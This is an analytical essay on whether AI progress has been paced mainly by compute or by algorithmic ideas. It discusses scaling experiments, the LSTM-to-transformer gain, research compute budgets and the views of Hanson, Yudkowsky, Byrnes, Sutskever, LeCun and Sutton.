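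Patel and Han gave good reasons not to apply their result directly to the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so removing useless text helps it greatly. A large model can learn from much more text, and strict filtering may leave too little. Many improvements in model design also make large training runs possible without reducing the compute needed for small ones, so an experiment with small models captures little of their benefit. Their test consisted mostly of fairly easy multiple-choice questions, which may favour text that resembles educational web pages.

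Gundlach doubts that data quality explains most of the progress in general language ability. Andrej Karpathy matched GPT-2's score on a common benchmark with about a third to a tenth as much training text, depending on the model's size. But OpenAI had probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, and with a poor balance between model size and data. Gundlach suspects that better text alone reduced the compute needed by only a factor of two to four over that period, and that the rest of the reduction came from using text more sensibly. He finds Millidge's claim more plausible for tests of specialised skills such as advanced mathematics.

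If Millidge is even partly right, the usual division into compute and algorithms hides a third cause, better training data. Paying experts to write examples is not a deep insight, and it fits Rodney Brooks's complaint that people had moved their knowledge into the training data. Filtering web pages with a learned program is closer to what Sutton recommended.

### Retraining GPT-2

Small models like GPT-2 provide some of the clearest evidence about progress at a fixed scale, because enthusiasts can now retrain them in minutes or hours. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that Gundlach analysed, entrants train a model with about 124 million parameters until its loss on a particular collection of text falls to 3.28. They all use the same data and eight Nvidia H100 chips, and every record comes with its code and training history.

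By 2026 the contestants had improved on the starting program about thirtyfold. Nearly all of this came from needing fewer FLOP, and only a factor of about 1.1 came from running the chips more efficiently. Gundlach spread the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives 1.6-fold a year, because the starting program imitated GPT-2 and the contestants could use anything the field had learned since. The contest began in 2024, and counting only its two years would give more than fivefold a year, so his rate depends heavily on the choice of period. Some of the winning tricks work only at this size, or only for this exact target.

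The price of matching GPT-2 has fallen much further. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training the largest version in 2019, and by 2026 Karpathy could match its results on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Byrnes suggested how this roughly 600-fold saving might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
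| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Fitting the program to the hardware | 2.5 | 14% |

He offered these factors as a plausible story and did not measure them separately. Still, they show how different the split between compute and algorithms looks when developers are trying to repeat an old result cheaply. Spending on compute cannot explain any of the improvement because spending fell, and cheaper hardware explains less than a third of it.

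### What the numbers allow each side to conclude

The most thorough study of the years up to 2023 supports the view that compute sets the pace, since it found that compute contributed more than better methods by both ways of dividing the credit. The experiments at fixed scale also suggest that methods improved fairly slowly, by less than twofold a year. But supporters of this view cannot claim that cheaper chips caused most of the progress, because better algorithms outpaced Moore's Law in image recognition.

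Someone who thinks insight is the limit can reply that compute alone would have achieved much less. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods and data improve tenfold, which is Ho's central guess for recent progress, then methods and data contribute more than compute. But estimates like this combine a few major inventions with data cleaning, purchased examples and many small adjustments, so they do not show that the field was waiting for rare, deep ideas of the kind Yudkowsky described in 2008.

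Growth accounting also doesn't identify what caused the growth. If researchers find better methods by running more experiments, compute deserves some of the credit assigned to algorithms. The reverse is true if better methods persuade investors to pay for larger data centres. A 42 percent share for algorithms is therefore compatible with either compute or ideas setting the pace.

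## Whether better algorithms themselves depend on more compute

In 2013 Hanson asked on Overcoming Bias whether better hardware might produce better algorithms. Computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, which hardly any other useful product could match, yet algorithms seemed to have improved at a similar rate, well within a factor of two. This puzzled him because the two are developed differently. Huge companies design chips through tightly coordinated research, while many small groups write algorithms for their own special problems and copy one another.

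### Hanson's explanation

Hanson considered four possible causes. Both technologies are digital, so developers can reason formally about their designs, but plenty of other digital technologies have improved more slowly. Developers in both fields use software tools, but the tools don't get much credit in descriptions of their work. New algorithms might make each generation of chips possible, but that was not what he had heard. He preferred the reverse, that hardware limits work on algorithms. Researchers may always have plenty of decent ideas, but most need too much computing power to explore on the machines they own. Faster machines let them try more ideas, and a few of these beat the best existing method.

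He then added that hardware could also matter because researchers may already know a better algorithm that is not worth using on small machines. Suppose one procedure takes n² steps on a problem of size n and another takes 1,000n. On a problem of size 100, the first needs 10,000 steps and the second 100,000, so the first is faster. On a problem of size one million, the second is a thousand times faster. Researchers could switch to it without any new discovery once their machines could handle the larger problem.

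Hanson drew testable predictions from his explanation. By 2013, chips were no longer getting much faster at serial work, in which each step waits for the one before, but they were still getting better at parallel work, in which many calculations happen at once. He therefore expected serial algorithms to improve more slowly, and parallel ones to keep improving as fast as before until parallel hardware slowed down too. He advised governments to subsidise research on hardware more than research on algorithms, because better algorithms would come anyway, if a bit later.

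### How his predictions fared

Hanson's starting point was too simple. Thompson and Sherry (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, drew on 57 textbooks and nearly 1,140 research papers and found no common rate of progress. About half of algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. But the survey supports his point about large problems. Algorithms improved more slowly than Moore's Law for moderate-sized problems and faster for very large ones, so much of the benefit went to people whose computers could handle them.

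Linear programming is a partial test of the serial prediction, because the standard methods mostly work through their steps in order. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared programs from 2001 with those of 2020 in *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020*. Better algorithms made linear programming 9 times faster, which is a doubling every six years, and better hardware made it 20 times faster, which is a doubling every four and a half years. For harder problems, in which some of the answers must be whole numbers, algorithms doubled in speed about every three and a half years. In the older benchmark that Hernandez and Brown describe, the time needed had halved every 13 months. Hardware and algorithms therefore seem to have slowed together, as Hanson expected.

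This evidence is weaker than it looks. Koch and colleagues warn that their figures considerably understate the progress in algorithms, since modern programs solve in seconds many problems that the old ones could not solve. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reproduces figures from Bob Bixby, a founder of two companies that sold such programs, showing a 3.5-million-fold gain between 1990 and 2019, excluding hardware improvements. The gain doubled every 16 months on average, with little sign of a slowdown.

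The parallel prediction did better. Neural networks, which need enormous numbers of multiplications at once, improved faster than almost anything else in computing. Even in linear programming, recent progress has come partly from methods that use GPUs effectively, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). But the same pattern would be expected if researchers simply worked on whatever suited the available chips. Hanson's prediction about a slowdown in parallel hardware remains untested, because AI chips have kept getting cheaper for the same performance.

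### Most improvements to language models are small

Hanson had no experiments that could separate an algorithm's contribution from that of the machine it ran on. Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments for language models to find out which inventions could explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues had inferred.

The researchers started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one part at a time with an older version. Then they measured how much more compute the altered model needed to get to a loss of 5.3 nats, a poor score that even the worst version could reach.

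| Newer method | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| An optimizer that sets a separate step size for each parameter | 1.67-fold |
| A better way of representing the order of the tokens | 1.44-fold |
| A newer formula for the artificial neurons | 1.17-fold |
| A newer schedule for the learning rate | Under 1.05-fold |

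When the researchers reversed four of these changes together to imitate the transformer of 2017, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although the results from reversing each change separately implied 3.55 times. They compare reversing one change alone to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than a real Model T because its other parts no longer fit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines had improved.

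For inventions that are hard to test in small models, Gundlach and colleagues relied on other people's measurements. They credited the mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of a network's many sections, with at most a twofold gain. Altogether they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. In experiments for *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han likewise found that six years of changes to model design and training gave only a 3.7-fold saving in compute at somewhat larger scale.

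### Two networks with different slopes

Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues compared networks over a range of sizes. Before the transformer, the standard network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads one token at a time and updates a running summary of what came before. A transformer can instead use the earlier tokens directly.

The researchers trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to about 20 million on the same web text. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats from every loss and fitted a power law to what remained, using the best result at each level of compute from 10^16 FLOP upwards. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the imitation of the 2017 transformer and 0.093 for the modern transformer. Newer parts therefore hardly changed how fast a transformer improved with compute, but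 replacing the LSTM with a transformer changed it a lot. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss.

An improvement whose compute-equivalent gain grows with the size of the training run is a scale-dependent innovation. To see why the gain grows, write the old method's loss above the floor as p/C^a and the new method's as q/C^b, where C is compute, p and q are constants, and b is larger than a. The two methods reach the same loss when

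p/C_old^a = q/C_new^b

Solving for the old method's compute gives

C_old = (p/q)^(1/a) × C_new^(b/a)

The compute-equivalent gain is C_old divided by C_new:

gain = (p/q)^(1/a) × C_new^(b/a − 1)

In terms of the old method's compute, the same gain is (p/q)^(1/b) × C_old^(1 − a/b). If a and b are equal, the exponent on compute is zero in both expressions, and the gain is the same at every scale. With the measured exponents, the gain grows as the 0.39 power of the transformer's compute, or as the 0.28 power of the LSTM's.

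For example, ten times as much compute reduces the part of a transformer's loss above the floor by 19 percent, while an LSTM needs about 24 times as much for the same reduction. So each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute makes its compute advantage over the LSTM about 2.4 times larger.

### Measured progress without a new idea

Epoch AI quotes gains from the first version of the study that lead to almost the same result. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The gain rose 4.1-fold while compute rose 30-fold, so it grew roughly as C^0.42, where C is the transformer's compute.

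If the compute used for leading models grows 4.2-fold a year, this gain rises by a factor of 4.2^0.42, or about 1.8, each year. An analyst who compared each year's largest transformer with an LSTM would therefore report 1.8-fold annual algorithmic progress, even if algorithms had not changed since 2017. That is just over half as many doublings as the nearly threefold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues found. Comparing the same models with the 2017 transformer would show no progress. A rate of algorithmic progress means little unless the analyst names the older method used for comparison.

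Gundlach and colleagues then used their curves to estimate the efficiency gain since 2012 at the compute of the leading models of 2023, which came to 3,360-fold. They attributed 88 percent of this gain, counted in doublings, to two scale-dependent innovations. The first was replacing LSTMs with transformers, and the second was switching from OpenAI's rule for dividing compute between model size and data to DeepMind's rule. Together these two multiply efficiency by about 1,300, and everything else the researchers counted multiplies it by about 2.6.

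The second innovation matters more in larger training runs. By the researchers' formula, the better rule cuts the compute needed by only about a fifth at 10^20 FLOP, but by a factor of about seven at 10^23. Counting this as progress since 2012 is odd, though, because nobody followed the worse rule until 2020. The reconstruction subtracts the losses caused by the worse rule from the transformer's gain, then counts the removal of those losses as a gain from the better rule. In effect, most of the 3,360-fold gain comes from one invention, the transformer, trained on a sensible amount of text.

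### How far to trust the reconstruction

The LSTM runs stopped short of 10^17 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the curves about five orders of magnitude further, so small errors in the slopes greatly affect the result. With the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, making the difference between the two exponents 25 percent smaller reduces the total from 3,360-fold to 485-fold, and making it 25 percent larger raises the total to 35,860-fold. The researchers' own revisions also changed the total. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML gives 6,930-fold, about twice the later figure. The finding that scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain is more robust, since it held under all of these variations.

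The LSTM may also have been weaker than necessary. It had a single layer at every size. The researchers found a two-layer version worse throughout their range, but one layer might not be best in a network a thousand times larger. The LSTM's training signal also reached back through only 32 tokens at a time. People have spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time on scaling LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues admit that better settings could narrow the gap. On the other hand, their transformer saw only 128 tokens at once, which probably hid some of its advantage with long documents. Droppo and Elibol also found, in a 2021 study of speech models, that transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs do, so the difference in slope probably isn't specific to this experiment.

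Researchers disagree about whether further inventions can change the slope. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general features of today's language models fix their exponents, and that most design changes can only shift the curve. The similar slopes of the old and modern transformers fit this view. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports the opposite. Its models grew deeper during training, in some cases by passing the text through the same layers more times. One matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with about a twentieth of the compute, and the savings grew with scale. If others confirm this result, the transformer will not be the only invention to have changed the slope.

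The gains from mixture-of-experts designs may also grow with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains than the twofold figure Gundlach and colleagues used. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20, and in both the advantage kept growing with compute. The two results differ on how fast it grows, but they suggest the reconstruction understates how much of the progress depended on scale.

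The reconstruction leaves out better training data and everything after pretraining, which might depend on scale in different ways. Forethought also cites a paper reporting that data filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Reasoning training probably helps more as compute grows, since it depends on a capable base model, but nobody has measured its compute-equivalent gain across a wide range of scales. Epoch AI points out that scale-dependent innovations cannot easily explain the period when models improved quickly with nearly the same training compute.

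The experiments are good evidence that part of measured algorithmic progress is really growth in compute, but they do not establish how large a part. The reconstruction falls short of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain by a factor of 6.5, and that estimate is so uncertain that even a perfect match would prove little.

### Compute spent on experiments

Scale-dependent innovations fit Hanson's suggestion that some methods work well only on large machines. His main explanation was that faster machines let researchers explore more ideas, and AI companies' budgets show how much they now explore. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, well over twice what it spent on running its models for customers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that 9.6 percent of the research and development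 spending went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

Two smaller Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final training runs made up 12.3 percent of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. These shares and OpenAI's are all rough, because they depend on assumptions about chip prices and how efficiently the developers used their chips. OpenAI's figures also come from documents it showed investors before the year had ended. Experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often than a final training run does.

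A company that already knew what worked could skip many of these experiments. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to put a larger share into final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai does not, so the question remains open.

Companies cannot do all their research on small models, partly because results often fail to carry over to larger ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Khatri and colleagues found the same with reinforcement learning methods. Researchers might also drop a very good idea because it fails on a small model. Epoch AI suggests, for example, that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2.

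These budgets show that companies think large experiments are worth the money, but not how much slower progress would be without them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) approaches that question by examining 36 innovations used to pretrain Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. For each one, it estimates the compute used for the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it.

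Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount of compute, mostly because they were faster ways of computing the same result, which researchers can confirm without a full training run. Barnett estimated that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if no project had been allowed more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Researchers facing such a limit would probably have used their compute more carefully, so the true share could be higher. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

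But Barnett's figures leave out some large costs. Papers seldom report the experiments that failed, and if nine ideas fail for each one that works, finding a good idea costs about ten times as much as the successful test. The paper that introduces an idea may also test it only on small models, leaving others to pay for testing it on large ones. And he could not count anything that companies kept secret. The small sums in his list are therefore compatible with OpenAI's billions, because the list mostly records the final tests of successful ideas, while OpenAI's budget covers the whole search.

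Among algorithmic innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the total used in each paper's experiments also grew 2.5-fold a year, about twice as fast as cheaper hardware would explain. If that continues, the typical project in 2028 will use 10^24 FLOP, about three times as much as GPT-3's training. This might be because the easy ideas are running out and the remaining ones help noticeably only in large models, but it might equally be because researchers use whatever compute they have.

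### What the transformer needed

The transformer accounts for most of the gain in the reconstruction, and its inventors used very little compute. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/8,000 of the compute used to train GPT-3. Google's researchers trained each model on a single machine with eight GPUs. In raw arithmetic, the fastest supercomputer of 2008 could have run all the experiments in about eleven hours, but nobody had thought of the transformer yet.

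This is strong evidence against crediting the whole 1.8-fold yearly gain to compute. An LSTM would also have improved with more compute, but each tenfold increase would have lowered its loss above the floor by 14 percent instead of 19. The invention made all later spending on compute more productive. Better returns also make investors more willing to pay for the next training run, so new ideas can speed up the growth of compute as well as being sped up by it.

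But Barnett's eleven-hour estimate leaves out several years of experiments by other people that the transformer's inventors built on. These included work on the optimizer and on earlier networks that could look back at selected words. Most of this work happened after 2012, when AlexNet's success on two gaming GPUs drew researchers back to neural networks. A supercomputer could have trained a small transformer in 2008, but few people then had much reason to try new kinds of neural network on one.

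Forethought also argues that if an invention's advantage grows with scale, more compute makes it harder to miss. If nobody had found the transformer by 2026, someone who tried a badly built version at today's scale might find it 100 times as efficient as an LSTM. That would be impossible to overlook, even though a good version would be 1,000 times as efficient. More compute would therefore reduce the skill needed to recognise a good idea. This seems right, but somebody still has to think of the design and decide to test it. Researchers also didn't need today's scale to notice the transformer's advantage, since it was already almost eightfold in the smallest comparison that Gundlach and colleagues made.

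Compute mattered far more to the invention's eventual value. Using the first version of the study, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain over the LSTM at 2025 compute levels with a 155-fold gain if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Measured in doublings, staying at that level would have eliminated about half of the progress. Nearly all of the remaining progress would still have come from the transformer.

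These results partly support both sides of the 2008 debate. Hanson was right that better hardware can account for much of what looks like progress in algorithms. But he expected that progress to consist of many small ideas, and in this reconstruction one large idea matters more than all the small ones together, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. The smooth improvement in measured efficiency is only weak evidence for many small ideas, because one invention combined with steady growth in compute would produce the same trend.

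## The case that missing ideas still set the pace

Those who make the strongest current case for the insight-limited view accept that scaling has worked. They argue that researchers used so much compute because they lacked better ideas, and that another kind of AI could do much more with much less compute. Even if such a design exists, it sets the pace only if someone finds it before growing compute makes today's designs good enough, or if today's designs can never be good enough.

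### Yudkowsky's reply to the scaling record

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky treats the arrival of human-level AI as depending on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute they would need given that knowledge. The compute needed falls as knowledge grows, and human-level AI arrives when the rising supply of compute meets that need. Forecasters have a reliable graph only for the supply, and nobody knows how to graph the need. By this reasoning, a huge training run shows how much compute the methods of its day needed, but it is weak evidence of how much the problem itself requires.

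Yudkowsky is confident that a good enough design would need less computation than a brain. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so whatever a person can recognise at a glance takes no more than about 100 steps in sequence, and the brain compensates with vast numbers of neurons working at once. A fast processor can imitate a thousand slow units by taking them in turn, but slow units can't match its speed when each step depends on the one before, so chips can use methods that brains cannot. He also estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows. These arguments make a design that needs less computation plausible, but they don't show that anyone is close to finding it. The AI that works best also runs on GPUs because its calculations are parallel, so the serial advantage of chips has mattered little so far.

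In a 2021 discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky called GPT-3 "some evidence" for the scaling view, because Dario Amodei had more or less predicted it. But it did not persuade him that a GPT with 3 × 10^14 parameters would match a human after 10^13 training steps. At the 10^16 operations per step he mentioned, that run would take 10^29 FLOP, more than 300,000 times the compute used for GPT-3. He expected that researchers would have to replace designs that have trouble using extra compute with better ones before they could reach general intelligence by scaling.

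Yudkowsky also claimed that learning any details of how the first general AI used compute would move people away from estimates based on the brain. Ngo answered that learning details had moved him away from Yudkowsky's position. He had once found the leap from chimpanzees to humans a compelling reason to expect a similar leap in AI, but then concluded that a sudden change in culture had caused part of the human leap, and that nothing equivalent would happen in AI training. Nate Soares, who was moderating, took Ngo to be asking Yudkowsky to clarify the claim or back down. Yudkowsky replied that explaining his theory of how to build such an AI would be harmful if the theory was true, and that arguments based on it would be unsound if it was false. That may be a good reason not to explain the theory, but it means nobody else can check the ideas behind his confidence.

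No training run, however large, can prove that a smaller one with a better design would have failed, so evidence against Yudkowsky's reply has to come from the search for designs that need less compute. If thousands of well-funded researchers kept looking and the compute needed for a fixed ability stopped falling, that would suggest they were near the minimum. It is still falling, as he expected. But in experiments that retrain small models, it has fallen less than twofold a year, and nobody has shown an improvement comparable to the transformer since 2017.

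His past surprises also count against him somewhat. In his debate with Hanson, he expected simple architectures to generalise better than Hanson thought they would, and they generalised better than he expected too. He wrote that AlphaGo, AlphaZero, GPT-2 and GPT-3 made him feel he had forgotten that his claims in the debate were only lower bounds on what such architectures could do.

In 2021 Yudkowsky also distinguished doing science from rearranging what people have written. When Ngo imagined a future GPT debating an economics professor, Yudkowsky asked whether its points would be new, and said that repeating good arguments from the internet would not count. He called GPT-3 "basically just Not Science Yet". AI had met his standard by November 2026, when a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Yudkowsky can fairly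 answer that the models which solve open problems needed more than added layers, since they have had reasoning training as well as more compute. But reasoning training is a fairly simple general method, and several companies had it within months.

### Byrnes's undiscovered core of intelligence

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the fullest recent argument that AI is missing an idea. He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He regards it as a single learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, yet people developed farming, science and rockets without any change to it. Neuroscientists have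 dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and none has produced a program of practical use.

Byrnes thinks that an AI built on this algorithm could learn to do anything a person can, on a single consumer gaming GPU, with a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. Chinchilla, a 2022 model, took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A thousandth of that is about two and a half times what OpenAI used to train the smallest GPT-3 model. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 could have done that much computation in a week, so if Byrnes is right, the world has had enough hardware for at least 18 years. He calls his estimate a guess based on his opinions about what the brain computes, and does not defend it in the essay.

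Compute that grows fivefold a year would match a thousandfold saving in a little over four years. The case that missing ideas set the timing therefore depends on a further claim, that language models will fall short however much compute they get. Byrnes believes this but says he won't argue for it in that piece. The test he proposes is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help. The Claude-based system that ran a San Francisco shop fell far short of that, losing about $30,000, though companies have released stronger models since.

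Another part of his case now looks weaker. He wrote that language models gain their power from imitating human text, which naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. Solving a mathematical problem that had defeated everyone for 167 years goes well beyond that limit. It shows that training on human text need not stop a system from discovering things, though it doesn't show that AI can run a business.

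Byrnes also has to explain why nobody has found such a profitable idea. He admits that such late breakthroughs are rare, but offers wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as examples that could have come years earlier. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, which remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, and was not sure that billions of dollars would have helped. Less than eighteen months later, AI that had cost billions to develop did help. He is still right that a short, elegant idea can stay hidden for a long time, but this example now shows that compute can help people find one.

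*Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* quotes a related objection from Ajeya Cotra. If the computation of one human lifetime were enough to train transformative AI, rich companies could already have afforded it by 2019, when the largest training run took about 10^23 FLOP. They had not produced such an AI, so she lowered the probability she gave that estimate. Byrnes answers that nobody knows the algorithm. A missing algorithm would explain the companies' failure, but so would a lifetime's computation being far too little, so the failure doesn't show which explanation is right.

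Byrnes expects researchers to need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence once the new approach does anything impressive. *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, assumes millions of person-years. Byrnes finds some support in the history of language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that the efficiency of learning algorithms has improved less than tenfold since 2018, not counting the switch to the transformer. If researchers get close to the best efficiency soon after settling on an approach, a new approach might mature quickly too.

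That history is at least as good evidence that computing power sets the pace. If improvements in learning algorithms contributed less than a tenfold gain in eight years, then compute and data accounted for most of the progress in that period. A simple core also doesn't guarantee quick development. A thirty-page guide could probably explain the core of a modern language model, yet many researchers needed years to get from the first transformer to useful agents.

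### What evolution and childhood supply

People learn from far less text than language models do. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 110 million words in fifteen years. Chinchilla trained on roughly a trillion words, about 9,000 times as many. The brain also runs on only 20 watts. Over twenty years, it uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, enough to run one 700-watt H100 chip for seven months. In that time, the chip running at full speed could do only about 6 percent of GPT-3's training.

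The difference in power use is weaker evidence for a missing idea about learning than the difference in data, because neurons and transistors are different hardware. Yudkowsky himself mocked this kind of reasoning by asking whether human-level AI would arrive once engineers could supply 20 watts to a computer. The difference in data is harder to dismiss, but a newborn does not start from nothing, and a teenager has had years of preparation.

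In the interview *Ilya Sutskever* (Patel, 2025), Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators and later OpenAI's chief scientist, recalled a point from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, that young people learn to drive after about ten hours of practice. Sutskever replied that their vision is already excellent. He thought he could recognise cars well enough for driving when he was five, and evolution may have supplied much of that ability, since our ancestors had needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years. Learning to drive in ten hours after sixteen years of life is more like few-shot learning than training from scratch. Similarly, after training on 300 billion tokens, GPT-3 learned to clean up garbled words from a hundred examples.

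Children also learn from what they see. If their eyes send the brain 20 megabytes a second, they take in more than 10^15 bytes over 16,000 waking hours by the age of four, around 200 times the size of Chinchilla's training text. As Sutskever noted, much of this is repetitive, because a five-year-old sees little variety at home. Even so, the comparison supports saying only that children learn from less text, not that they learn from less data overall.

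Sutskever's best counterargument is that people learn mathematics and programming from few examples and make fewer strange mistakes than AI does, even though both skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concludes that people may have a better way of learning. The size of the genome supports this. Its three billion letters hold at most about 750 megabytes, while Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Evolution could have stored a good learning algorithm in the genome, but not that much knowledge.

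Evolution also supplies motives. Sutskever described a man whose brain damage had removed his emotions. He could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that emotions help people judge whether they are doing well long before a result arrives. If so, some of the brain's advantage comes from goals that evolution refined over a very long search. Yudkowsky recalled a forecaster who, around 2006, estimated that search at roughly 10^43 operations. Yudkowsky rejected the figure as a guide to AI because engineers search so differently from evolution. His objection is sound, but the brain's existence shows only that an efficient learner is possible, not that people can find one with little computing power.

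### What Sutskever and LeCun think is missing

Sutskever, who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He thinks another age of research has begun, "just with big computers". In the 1990s, he says, people had good ideas, but their computers were too small to show that the ideas worked. Now, he argues, compute is plentiful and there are more companies than ideas. He does not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

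His main complaint was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every standard trick. A second student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. Companies may widen this gap by choosing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on.

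Sutskever also discussed value functions, which estimate partway through a task whether it is going well. In chess, for example, losing a piece is a bad sign long before the game ends. A model that learns only from the final result has to finish thousands of steps before it gets any feedback, while a value function could detect a wrong turn much earlier. But Sutskever said that a model can do the same things without a value function, just more slowly, so by his account the idea only saves compute. He considers some ideas about generalisation more fundamental, but he declined to describe them because companies no longer discuss such things freely.

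He predicted that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", and expected a system that learns as well as a human in 5 to 20 years. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. The clarified position is easier to defend, because in the year after the interview the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose above its earlier trend and pretraining loss fell faster than before. He also described a model that fixes one bug by introducing another, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. That example has become less convincing, because by late 2026 coding agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

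None of this shows that models now generalise as well as people. Most of the fast progress has been in subjects with many practice problems and checkable answers, and the Epoch AI measure built from unusual machine-learning tasks showed no acceleration. A good test would be to give a model and a capable person the same small amount of experience in an unfamiliar job and compare how well they do it.

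LeCun thinks the missing part is a model of the physical world. He thinks a system should learn how the world behaves by watching and acting, so that it can predict the results of an action before taking it. In his view, learning to predict text cannot teach a system enough about this. His driving example is still good evidence that machines learn inefficiently, because driverless cars have needed vastly more than ten hours of driving. But driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, so inefficient learning did not prevent a useful result. Developers made up for it with more driving data, simulation and engineering.

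### Sutton's agents that never stop learning

Sutton thinks language models depend too heavily on human knowledge to follow his lesson. He wants agents that learn throughout their lives, whereas today's developers usually train a model, fix its parameters and release it. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says people once didn't need the phrase "continual learning" because all learning was continual. He and Javed argue from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. They conclude that whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that it must keep updating.

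Sutton estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. Continual learning is difficult because training a neural network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. He says the ideas behind continual backpropagation make this "totally curable". The algorithm keeps replacing a few of the network's least useful units with new ones. It was designed mainly for a related problem, in which a network trained for a long time loses its ability to learn anything new, so researchers still need to show that these ideas can cure forgetting in a model with a trillion parameters.

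Sutskever agrees with Sutton about continual learning. He imagines a finished superintelligence as something like a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. He points out that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely instead on learning as they go.

In 2026 companies largely managed without this ability by replacing their models every few months. A model can also keep notes and reread them, which is enough for many tasks but may not be enough for work that depends on months of experience in one place, such as running the San Francisco shop. Sutton and Javed also call training on artificial data "a big mistake", but artificial text helped make Qwen3 far better than Llama 2. Oak Lab has existed only since July 2026, so it has had little time to produce results supporting Sutton's alternative.

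### Sending chips or papers back to 2008

Readers of the post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argued over whether researchers in 2008 would have gained more from modern chips or from modern papers. One reader favored the papers, expecting that researchers could have used them to build a small GPT within a year. 1a3orn, who wrote the post, answered that AlexNet combined existing techniques and needed GPUs to make a deep network practical.

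The same reader argued that if compute had been the main limit, the richest organisations, including governments, should have controlled the best models. In 2023, however, almost any technology company with skilled researchers seemed able to raise enough money to build models nearly as good. The evidence for compute has since grown stronger, because by late 2026 Anthropic was spending on it at a rate of almost $40 billion a year. The evidence is still mixed, though, because GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4 with about a fifth of the training compute.

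Others defended Yudkowsky's old claim about desktop computers by noting that a trained language model can run on a laptop. Perhaps thinking takes little computing power, and only the search for the right parameters takes a lot. The reply was that a small model with fixed parameters on a 2023 laptop is nothing like a human-level mind that learns on a 2008 desktop. That is right about the evidence so far, but it leaves open what a future method might do.

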